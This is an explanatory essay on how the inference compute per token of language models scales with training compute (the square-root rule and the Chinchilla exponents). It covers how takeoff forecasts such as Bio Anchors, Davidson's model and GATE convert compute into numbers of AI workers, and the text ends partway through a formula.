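# How the compute cost of running an AI model grows with the compute used to train it, and what this means for projected numbers of AI workers

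## What the rule claims and why takeoff models need it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Training it takes a large amount of computation once, and each use then takes a small amount. Forecasters who want to know how many AI systems the world's chips could run at some future date need to know how much computation each use will take, but they cannot measure this for a model that nobody has built. Many use a shortcut called the square-root rule, under which the computation a model needs to process a given piece of text grows as the square root of the computation used to train it. For example, by this rule, a model trained with 100 times as much computation as the last one needs 10 times as much to process the same text.

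### Doing a task and automating it

These forecasts come from takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI capability and its economic effects grow as AI automates work. That work includes AI research, so the models contain a loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. The strength of the loop depends on what AI systems can do and how many of them there are.

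AI may be able to do a task even when there is too little compute to replace everyone who does it. Suppose a model translates contracts as well as a professional, 10,000 people translate contracts for a living, and the available chips can run the equivalent of 200 translators. The model can take over only 2 percent of the work until somebody adds chips or builds a model that needs less compute to run. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines separate terms for the two conditions. AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations could make the necessary engineering and workflow changes within a year and would profit from doing so. It can "readily automate" the task only if there is also enough compute to run copies in place of every human now doing it.

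Davidson adds in a note that in his model a shortage of compute for running AI rarely holds automation back. The number of AI workers, each being the amount of running AI that does the work of one human, still matters for two reasons. Compute is abundant in the model partly because of how much compute he assumed an AI needs to run, which is the number in dispute. And once AI has taken over a task, output at that task still depends on how many AI workers are doing it.

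Whether a given number of AI workers is large also depends on the work they do. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a rough calculation by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the capacity in 2025 to run about 7 million workers on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Even if those 7 million could do everything a person can, the world's working population would be about a hundred times larger. But if they were all assigned to AI research, they would outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies, on the order of 10,000 people, by several hundred times.

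### What one token costs

Language models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so 750 words is roughly 1,000 tokens. A model's parameters are the numbers that make it up, and N is how many it has. Training means adjusting them until the model predicts text well, and inference means using the finished model. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the rate of computation, in operations per second.

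To predict the next token, chips run a forward pass, which takes the numbers that represent the text through the model's layers in order. For each token, the chips multiply each parameter by one input and add the product to a running sum. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token, so one with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP for every token it reads or writes.

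*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the estimate with a second term for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. For the paper's standard model shape, the ratio of this term to 2N is the number of tokens in the text divided by 12 times the model's width, which is the number of values the model carries for each token from layer to layer. At a width of 10,000 and the 1,024 tokens that the paper mostly uses, attention adds less than 1 percent, and the paper drops it. At the same width, attention would equal 2N at 120,000 tokens, so the usual figure of 2N is too low for very long texts.

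Training costs more per token, because the forward pass is only the start of it. Software compares the model's prediction with the token that in fact came next, then works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice the computation of the forward pass: each layer needs one calculation to send the error on to the layer before it and another, of similar size, to correct its own parameters. The sum is 2N + 4N, or 6N FLOP per token. For a training run on D tokens,

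C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute. With 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, C comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Researchers still use this estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it with N as the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. In a dense model, all parameters are active. The formula best fits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of existing text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model writes answers and the training process makes the good ones more likely. For this stage, the same paper counts 2N FLOP per token for a forward pass to write the answer, 2N for a forward pass through a reference model, and 6N for the ordinary training cost, a total of 10N.

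Anyone judging someone else's setting should check which factor it uses. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level systems the first developers could run, writes training compute as 2 × parameters × training tokens, which leaves out the backward pass. For a known training budget and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, using 2 instead of the correct 6 overestimates both the number of parameters and the compute needed to generate each token by a factor of about 1.7.

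### From cost per token to number of workers

An AI worker that gets through tokens at a certain speed ties up FLOP/s in proportion. Dividing the computation available for inference by the share that one worker ties up gives the quantity that takeoff models need:

workers = available inference FLOP/s ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per worker)

A million chips that each deliver 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful work provide 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total. If a model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and a worker needs 10 tokens per second, each worker requires 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the chips can support 50 million workers. If the developers then train a successor with 100 times the compute, the square-root rule implies that it uses 10 times as much compute per token, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP, and the same chips can support 5 million workers.

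What the rule supplies is FLOP per token, and it does so only relative to a model whose cost the forecaster already knows:

new cost per token = old cost per token × √(new training compute ÷ old training compute)

The rule rests on the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, under which developers with more training compute should increase parameters and training tokens in about equal proportion. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) offers a stronger rule of thumb, that the FLOP needed for an inference is close to the square root of the FLOP used in training. That rule gives too high a figure for the example above, where the square root of 1.2 × 10²⁴ is about 1.1 × 10¹², more than five times the 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP that the model needs per token. Anyone starting from a reference model needs only the claim that inference compute grows with the square root of training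 compute, and is safer using it.

The training compute in the formula is physical compute, the number of operations the chips carry out. Takeoff models often track effective compute instead, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If better algorithms double effective compute while N and D stay the same, then training compute (6ND) and compute per token (2N) are also unchanged, and the rule gives no reason to expect each token to take more compute. Using effective compute in the square root therefore adds an increase in compute per token that the 2N and 6ND estimates do not support.

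Under the square-root rule, a 10,000-fold rise in training compute means that each token takes 100 times as much compute to generate. A forecaster who holds the FLOP per token flat will therefore count 100 times as many AI workers on the same chips as one who applies the rule. *Counting AGIs* quotes the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who starts from the rule and then argues that better algorithms would roughly cancel the increase and leave the price of a token about flat.

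The rule does not determine available inference FLOP/s, the numerator of the worker formula. That depends on how many chips there are, how fast they run, how much of the time they do useful work, and what share their owners give to inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates how many tokens per second the world's existing chips could produce. Other forecasters assume that a developer finishes training a model and then uses the same chips to run it. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* applies the rule to this case. For a training run of fixed length, the cluster's FLOP/s must grow in proportion to training compute, while the compute needed per token grows only as the square root of training compute. A developer that scales up training 100-fold can therefore run ten times as many copies of the new model as it could of the old one, which is the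 opposite of the result in the million-chip example. Whether the square-root rule makes AI workers scarcer or more plentiful over time depends on what the forecaster assumes about chips.

The same essay uses 4 FLOP per parameter per token, although the arithmetic gives 2, to allow for chips that reach only half their rated speed. This is reasonable if the formula's numerator uses the rated speed. If the numerator already counts only useful work, as in the example, the adjustment counts the idle time twice.

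The rule doesn't specify how many tokens per second each worker needs, and this may well be the least certain input. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work as poorly measured. One option is to match the speed of human thought. Epoch AI puts this at about 380 words per minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day, or 8 per second. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to finish the same job, or far fewer, and the projected number of workers is inversely proportional to the tokens each one needs. Chips can also run around the clock, so a worker who gets through 240,000 tokens per day needs less than 3 tokens per second on average. A forecaster who enters 8 is in effect counting workers who work 24 hours a day.

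The formula also treats all ways of supplying tokens as equal. Ten systems producing 10 tokens per second each count the same as one system producing 100, although some jobs can easily be split among many workers and others must be done one step at a time.

### Four developments that strain the rule

The square-root rule assumes that developers build dense models, choose the model size that gives the best performance for the training budget, and run the same model they trained. Current practice differs from these assumptions in several ways.

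In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the compute per token depends on the active parameters. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) therefore uses active parameters instead of the full count when it estimates training compute. Developers who expect heavy use also overtrain, which means they train a smaller model on more tokens than would be best for the training budget alone, as *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) recommends. The extra training does not increase the compute per token when the model is used. Distillation trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher, so users can run the student even though much of the compute behind its abilities went into the teacher. Many models now also write a long reasoning trace before answering. This shifts compute from training to use, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI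 Governance* describes, and raises the number of tokens an AI worker needs, which the square-root rule does not cover.

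## Deriving the square-root rule

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of training compute and must decide how large a model to train. Since C = 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. A very large model trained on very little text predicts text badly, and so does a very small model trained on a lot of it. The best size is somewhere in between, and the square-root rule is a claim about how that size grows with the compute budget.

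### Minimising the loss

Researchers score a model's predictions by its loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the tokens that in fact came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper behind the Chinchilla scaling law, modelled the loss of a dense model as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate the positive constants E, A, B, α and β from training runs.

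The budget ties D to N, because D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only choice:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 percent more tokens. The developer can only buy one by giving up the same percentage of the other, so no small change helps. Replacing D with C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

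N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

G does not depend on the budget, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). A dense model needs about 2N FLOP per token, so the compute per token grows with the same exponent. If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, which gives the square-root rule. If β is smaller than α, the data term of the loss falls more slowly with extra data than the parameter term does with extra parameters. Keeping the two terms in balance then requires tokens to grow faster than parameters, so N grows more slowly than the square root of C.

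The square-root rule therefore depends on whether α and β are about equal, which we can't determine from the algebra. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that both are one third, and finds that the Chinchilla data and a second set of training runs, Farseer, agree with this. Most of the evidence, though, comes from fitting curves to experimental results.

### Three estimates of the exponent

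Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent in three ways.

1. They trained models of many sizes for four different lengths each. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the size with the lowest loss, and then fitted a power law to the winners. The exponent was 0.50.
2. They fixed nine training budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of various sizes at each. Plotted against model size, the losses for one budget form a valley, and a parabola fitted to the valley locates the bottom. The exponent was 0.49.
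3. They fitted the loss formula itself to the final losses from all these runs. This gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and an exponent of 0.46.

They then tested the result on one large model. DeepMind, where they worked, had already trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. The second method also gave similar exponents on other text, with 0.50 on a different collection of web pages and 0.53 on computer code.

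The second method also has a weakness, because it fits a parabola to a valley that is only roughly parabolic. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this approximation biases the estimated best size even on artificial data with no noise. With published data for Meta's Llama 3 models, the bias would lead a developer to choose too small a model and waste about 6.5 percent of a 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP budget, which is a modest error for a forecaster. Fitting the loss formula directly largely avoids the bias, but a replication later found that Hoffmann's team had done that fit incorrectly.

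### The earlier exponent of 0.73

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27. If this were right, a model trained with 100 times as much compute would take 29 times as much compute to generate each token, compared with 10 times under the square-root rule.

Hoffmann's team compared the two recommendations at 10²¹ FLOP. They trained one model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the older law recommends, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. The team attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of training, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, however short.

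Later work points to other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to embedding parameters, the entries in the table that turns each token into the numbers a model works with. Kaplan's team left these out of N. They are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but many of Kaplan's models were small enough for the omission to matter. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range and left out the embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out.

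Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older experiment and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two datasets. They started with exponents of 0.84 and 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to about 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, because the original warm-up had taken up most of the smallest models' training. Hoffmann had blamed a learning-rate schedule that didn't match the length of each run, but fixing this only lowered the exponent to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other training settings for each model size, without lowering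 the learning rate during training, gave 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other.

The two papers explain the discrepancy differently, but both attribute it to choices that distort results for small models much more than for large ones, and both find an exponent near one half. A forecaster has little reason to use 0.73 for a large dense model today.

### What the replication corrected

The third Chinchilla estimate, 0.46, was still below the other two, and its reported interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, excluded them. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from the position and colour of each point in a published chart. They refitted the loss formula to 240 of the points and got α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. These values give an exponent of 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02, which agrees with the first two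 methods.

The replication team found two errors in the original paper. First, Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting error over their runs instead of summing it, so the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains the narrow interval, which the replication team estimated would have needed about 600,000 training runs. Second, the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone overstates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

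Any calculation that uses the constants printed in the original paper will contain these errors. At a training budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, those constants give an optimal model size of about 0.7 trillion parameters, while the corrected ones give about 2.3 trillion. The original constants therefore make the estimated compute per token more than three times too low.

The correction also lowered the recommended number of training tokens per parameter from about 70 to about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used to train Chinchilla. But the estimate is imprecise far beyond the data. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40.

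### What the robustness study varied

The parameter counts used in these fits were also in some doubt. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the counts in the original paper differ from those a standard formula gives for the same architectures, by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. They refitted the loss formula with the reported counts, with the standard formula's counts, and with counts from a modified formula that reproduces most of the reported ones. All three fits gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, with only a slight downward trend as compute rises.

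They then distorted the parameter counts to test how robust the result was. Multiplying every count by the same number moved the best ratio up or down but left its trend flat. Random noise mostly widened the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model tilted the trend, because a fixed amount is a larger share of a small model than of a large one. At the extremes, which added or removed about 40 million parameters when the smallest model had only 42 million, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 while β hardly changed. With β near 0.37, that would put the exponent for model size between about 0.65 and 0.43. Stretching or compressing the whole range of sizes also tilted the trend.

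Leaving out embedding parameters is the same kind of error as subtracting a fixed amount, so this result fits Pearce and Song's account of the 0.73. The study shows that the Chinchilla exponent stays about the same despite the errors researchers have found in the parameter counts. But it reuses the same training runs, so it doesn't test whether other data or newer training methods would give the same exponent.

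### Cost per token in terms of R

The later corrections are easier to make with a version of the rule that uses tokens per parameter directly. Let R be this ratio, so that D = R × N. Then training compute is

C = 6ND = 6RN²

and solving for N gives N = √(C/(6R)). The cost per token is twice that:

FLOP per token = 2√(C/(6R))

At R = 20 this becomes √(C/30), so the square root of training compute, √C, is too high by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. This explains the gap in the earlier example.

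We can check the arithmetic with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing by 30 and taking the square root gives 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which is twice its parameter count.

For a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 850 times larger than Chinchilla's, the formula gives 4.1 × 10¹² FLOP per token for running the model, 29 times as much as for Chinchilla. The model would have about 2 trillion parameters and need about 41 trillion training tokens.

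The compute needed to run the model on each token is inversely proportional to the square root of R, so an error in R causes a proportionally smaller error in that compute. If the best ratio at this scale were 4 instead of 20, each token would take 2.2 times as much compute, and if it were 40, each would take 30 percent less.

### Level and exponent

The cost per token grows as the square root of C only while R stays the same. Suppose instead that R grows as C^ρ. Since R is in the denominator under the square root, the cost then grows as

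C^((1−ρ)/2)

For example, if ρ = 0.1, the exponent is 0.45. If R falls as compute rises, ρ is negative and the exponent is above one half. For models that follow the loss formula exactly, Schaeffer and colleagues derive ρ = (α−β)/(α+β). Substituting this into the expression above gives the original exponent, β/(α+β).

The effect on a forecast therefore depends on how R differs from 20. If R is higher or lower by the same factor at every training budget, the compute needed to run a model is multiplied by √(20/R) and the exponent stays at one half. If R instead rises or falls as the budget grows, the exponent changes, and the gap from the square-root rule widens with every further increase in training compute.

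Several findings concern only the level of the best R. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports best ratios of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two modern web datasets, with no significant trend in compute. At those ratios, each token takes 30 to 40 percent more compute to process than at R = 20, for small and large models alike. The best R also depends on how the software splits text into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant. If a developer switches from tokens that average four bytes to tokens that average five, the best R therefore falls from 20 to 16. Each token then takes 12 percent more compute to process but carries 25 percent more text.

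The level varies, as expected, because the best ratio is sensitive to B/A. When α and β are equal, the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α). With α = 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. If better data or a new architecture doubled B/A, the best ratio would rise roughly sevenfold, but the exponent would still be one half.

*Skaling* (2026) challenges the exponent as well. It estimates the best allocation from its training runs in two ways that do not assume any formula for the loss. In both, the best R falls as compute rises, with ρ at −0.14 and −0.15, which imply exponents for the cost per token of about 0.57 and 0.58. The paper's own formula gives a ρ of −0.11 and an exponent of about 0.56, while the Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same data, gives +0.03 and about 0.49. The estimated costs per token differ more than the exponents do. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times beyond the data,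 the Chinchilla formula calls for about 380 tokens per parameter and the alternatives for 20 to 40, so the costs differ by a factor of three to four. Several other papers find a flat ratio, so it is too early to abandon an exponent of one half because of one recent paper, but its results are a reason to also run a forecast with about 0.55.

When a forecaster scales up from a reference model, the value of R cancels as long as both models have the same R. If R differs, the forecaster may mistake a one-off change for a trend. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP at R = 20 and the next with 10²⁶ FLOP at R = 80. Inference compute per token rises only fivefold, and a power law fitted to the two models has an exponent of 0.35. If the company then keeps R at 80, the next 100-fold rise in training compute will raise inference compute per token tenfold, while the fitted power law predicts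 fivefold. The forecaster can't tell from two models whether R will keep rising, and needs some other reason to expect it before relying on the fitted exponent.

### How errors in the exponent compound

If training compute rises 10,000-fold, the compute used per token rises by a factor of 10,000 raised to the exponent. Each 0.01 added to the exponent increases that factor by about 10 percent. The table shows what the published estimates imply. Its last column gives the number of AI workers that a fixed stock of chips could run, relative to the number under the square-root rule.

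| Estimate | Exponent | Rise in cost per token | Workers relative to the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 0.50 | 100× | 1.0 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, second method | 0.49 | 91× | 1.1 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method, uncorrected | 0.46 | 69× | 1.4 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.513 | 113× | 0.9 |
| *Skaling*, proposed formula | 0.555 | 166× | 0.6 |
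| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 832× | 0.12 |

Without the 0.73, the estimates stay within a factor of about two and a half of one another. The statistical uncertainty in the replication is smaller. An 80 percent interval around 0.513 runs from about 0.49 to 0.54, so the compute needed to run a model would rise by between 91 and 139 times. This error is tolerable in a forecast that already relies on a guess about how many tokens a worker needs.

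The error matters more in a forecasting model that extrapolates further, or that feeds the number of workers back into the speed of AI research, since each round then starts with the previous round's error. Errors compound only over the range of the extrapolation, so a forecaster can shrink them by starting from a more recent AI model.

### What the law leaves open

All of these exponents come from runs far smaller than those in takeoff models. The largest budget in Hoffmann's second method was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is more than 100,000 times larger. The paper's only two large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, have the same budget, so they test the recommended model size at that budget but cannot test the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best size begin to grow more slowly at the top of their range, and warned that they might still be overestimating it for large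 budgets. Nearly all of their training text was new to the model, so the experiments don't cover a developer who runs short of text and has to repeat it.

The law also predicts only pretraining loss. A model with lower loss is usually more useful, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most of the tests the team ran. But the formula doesn't account for how well a model writes code or finishes a week's work, or for the later training that teaches it to do so. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in how much of a human worker's job they can do.

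The law also doesn't predict what companies will build, because it leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training, which is the reason companies overtrain. Overtraining raises the loss only slightly at first, because for a fixed training budget the loss is nearly flat around the best model size. With the replication's constants, a model half the best size for Chinchilla's budget, trained on twice the tokens, would have a loss of about 1.979 instead of 1.974 and would need half as much compute to generate each token.

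The formula 2√(C/(6R)) still holds for such a model. It follows from the compute needed to train a dense model, 6ND, and to run it, 2N, and does not assume that the developer minimised any quantity. Only the value R = 20 comes from the Chinchilla law, and a forecaster who expects companies to choose a different ratio can use that instead.

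## How takeoff models turn training compute into workers

Few takeoff models use 2√(C/(6R)) unchanged. Some add a factor for skills that are slow to learn, some start from estimates of how much computation a human brain does, and some set the compute needed to run each task separately, with no reference to tokens. For the same training run, these choices can change the projected number of AI workers by a factor of a hundred or more.

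### Bio Anchors and horizon length

Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, estimates when developers will have enough compute to train an AI that transforms the economy. Davidson built his takeoff model on it, and Epoch AI names Cotra's work as an inspiration for its own model, GATE. Cotra measures the size of an AI by the FLOP/s it needs while working, so that she can compare it with a brain. Training compute then follows from

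C ∝ F × h × N^a

where F is the FLOP/s needed to run the AI, N^a is proportional to the number of examples that a model with N parameters must learn from, and h is the horizon length. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his 2023 work, explains horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts text can check its guess as soon as it sees the next token. A model that is learning to manage a research project might have to work for months before it finds out whether it did well.

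F is proportional to N, so C grows as h × N^(1+a). Solving for the running cost gives

F ∝ (C/h)^(1/(1+a))

If a = 1, the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as in the Chinchilla law, and this gives the square-root rule with C/h in place of C. Cotra wrote before Chinchilla and put a at about 0.8, which gives an exponent of 0.56. With that exponent, 100 times the training compute raises the compute needed to run the model about 13-fold, rather than the 10-fold of the square-root rule.

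A longer horizon raises the compute needed to train a model but not to run it, because the finished model no longer has to learn from each attempt. Suppose training compute rises 10,000-fold, with a factor of 100 used for a longer horizon and the remaining factor of 100 for a larger model and more examples. Running compute grows with the square root of that remaining factor, so it rises 10-fold. A forecaster who took the square root of the whole increase would get 100-fold.

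Davidson compares two real systems that differ in this way. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, had 117 million parameters and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Based on training compute alone, the square-root rule implies that AlphaStar would need about 140 times as much compute per step as GPT-1, but the two are nearly the same size. Davidson thinks AlphaStar's longer horizon explains part of the difference in training compute, along with noisier data and a training method in which many versions of the system play one another.

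He also calls the concept's usefulness debatable, and nobody has a good way to measure the horizon h for a job such as running a laboratory. The possible values of h span a huge range, and raising it from one second to one year multiplies training compute by about 30 million without changing the compute needed to run the model.

### A spreadsheet with one pass per second

Davidson applied this reasoning in a small 2023 spreadsheet, which credits Lukas Finnveden for help. It uses the formula

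training compute = 3hkmp²

Here p is the number of parameters, k is the FLOP per parameter in a forward pass, and m is the number of training tokens per parameter. A forward pass takes kp FLOP, training on a token takes three times that because of the backward pass, and the model trains on mp tokens. The horizon length h multiplies the total. With k = 2 and h = 1, the formula becomes 6mp², which the previous section wrote as 6RN².

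The spreadsheet's main case is a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, Davidson's best guess for the largest run by 2035, with k = 1.5, m = 20 and h = 3. Solving for p gives 1.92 × 10¹³ parameters, and multiplying by k gives 2.89 × 10¹³ FLOP for a forward pass. The usual formula, √(C/30), gives 5.77 × 10¹³, exactly twice as much. Most of the difference comes from h, which lowers the compute per forward pass by a factor of √3. The rest comes from Davidson's value of k, which is taken from Bio Anchors and is below the standard value of 2.

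The spreadsheet then calculates how many AIs the developer could run if it stopped training and used the same chips to run the model. The training run lasted 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, so the chips can do 10²² FLOP/s. Dividing this by the 2.89 × 10¹³ FLOP/s needed to run each AI gives 346 million AIs.

That last division treats FLOP per forward pass as FLOP per second, which is correct only if each AI makes one pass per second. For a language model, that means reading or writing one token per second. At 10 tokens per second, the same chips would run about 35 million AIs. Forecasters can easily make this mistake when they move from Bio Anchors, which gives the size of an AI in FLOP/s, to language models, for which the natural unit is FLOP per token.

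Another version of the spreadsheet avoids the problem. It labels the result as FLOP per forward pass, calculates how many tokens per second the chips can produce, and divides that rate by 10 tokens per second per task. With h = 1.5, a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP leaves enough chips for 4.2 million tasks at once, and a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP leaves enough for 42 million. This 10-fold rise for 100 times the training compute matches the earlier case in which a developer reuses its training chips.

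### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's main model, the Full Takeoff Model, measures computation in 2020-FLOP, the number of FLOP a task would take with 2020 algorithms. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a person can, and his central estimates are 10³⁶ FLOP to train one and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run it.

Davidson then adjusts for the advantages that AI workers have over people, allowing a factor of 3 because they do not sleep or take time off and a factor of 2 for better motivation. Together these reduce the compute for one human-equivalent worker to about 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. According to a comment on the forum post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, training an AGI by default takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one for a year of 250 eight-hour days. At 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, that working year takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which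 matches the comment's ratio if training takes about 10³⁶ FLOP. For research, Davidson allows another factor of 10 because AI can think faster, which reduces the requirement to 1.67 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The earlier figure of about 3 tokens per second already spreads a day's work over 24 hours, so dividing by the factor of 3 again would double-count the advantage of working around the clock.

Davidson's figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for running the AI comes from the Bio Anchors estimate for AGI, adjusted for AI that can do only some tasks, and not from the Chinchilla law. It is 100 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s he cites as a standard median estimate for the human brain.

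For a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP, the square-root rule with 20 tokens per parameter gives 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per token. At one token per second, that is within a factor of two of Davidson's figure. At 10 tokens per second, it is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 18 times his figure. A horizon h of about 330 could account for the 18-fold difference, and Davidson does expect AGI to need long horizons if it takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train. His default figure for running compute would then depend on that expectation being right.

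Another of Davidson's examples comes much closer to the square-root rule. He supposes that an AGI takes 10³² FLOP to train over four months and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, and that a tenth of the training chips then run AGIs that do software research. This gives 100 million AGIs. Under the square-root rule, each AGI would take 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run at 10 tokens per second, which gives about 55 million. Davidson adds that if training took 10³⁶ FLOP because of long horizons, while the compute needed to run each AGI stayed the same, there would be orders of magnitude more AGIs. Under the square-root rule with no change in horizon, each one would take 100 times as much compute to run, so the number of AGIs would grow 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold.

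### Easier tasks

In the Full Takeoff Model, smaller AIs do the easier work. The first 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn for doing them, need AI that runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what AGI needs. Davidson makes running compute vary less across tasks than training compute for two reasons. Under Chinchilla scaling, a 10-fold increase in running compute goes with a 100-fold increase in training compute. A longer horizon length also raises training compute without raising running compute.

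His best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much training compute as AI that can do the first 20 percent of tasks. By default, AGI also takes 100 times as much compute to run. Since 100 is the square root of 10,000, this is the difference Chinchilla scaling would give if none of the extra training compute went to longer horizons. If harder tasks also have longer horizons, the difference in compute needed to run the AI should be smaller than 100-fold.

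Davidson would not be surprised by a training gap as small as 10-fold or as large as 100-million-fold. If a user changes the training gap but keeps the 100-fold difference in running compute, the exponent changes too. The exponent equals the number of orders of magnitude in the difference in running compute, divided by the number in the training gap. A training gap of two orders of magnitude gives an exponent of 1, and a gap of eight gives 0.25.

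The same problem arises when a user lowers the training requirement. Suppose someone thinks AGI will take 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train instead of 10³⁶. The square-root rule then gives 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second. If the user leaves the running compute at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the takeoff model will project 100 times fewer AI workers than the rule implies. This matters most when training requirements are low, because the chips freed up after a small training run may not be able to run enough AI workers to replace the people doing the work.

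Davidson estimates how many AGIs the world could run by dividing the available FLOP/s by the FLOP/s needed for the most demanding task. He calls this conservative because many tasks need much less. How conservative it is depends on the mix of work. If half the AI workers need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each and half need 10¹⁵, the average is about 5 × 10¹⁶, so the chips can run only about twice as many workers as he estimates. They could run many times more only if nearly all the work were easy.

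### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that links investment in AI to automation and growth. It separates what training and inference contribute. More training compute widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and more inference compute increases the number of digital workers on each of them. For task i,

workers = C_I ÷ R_i

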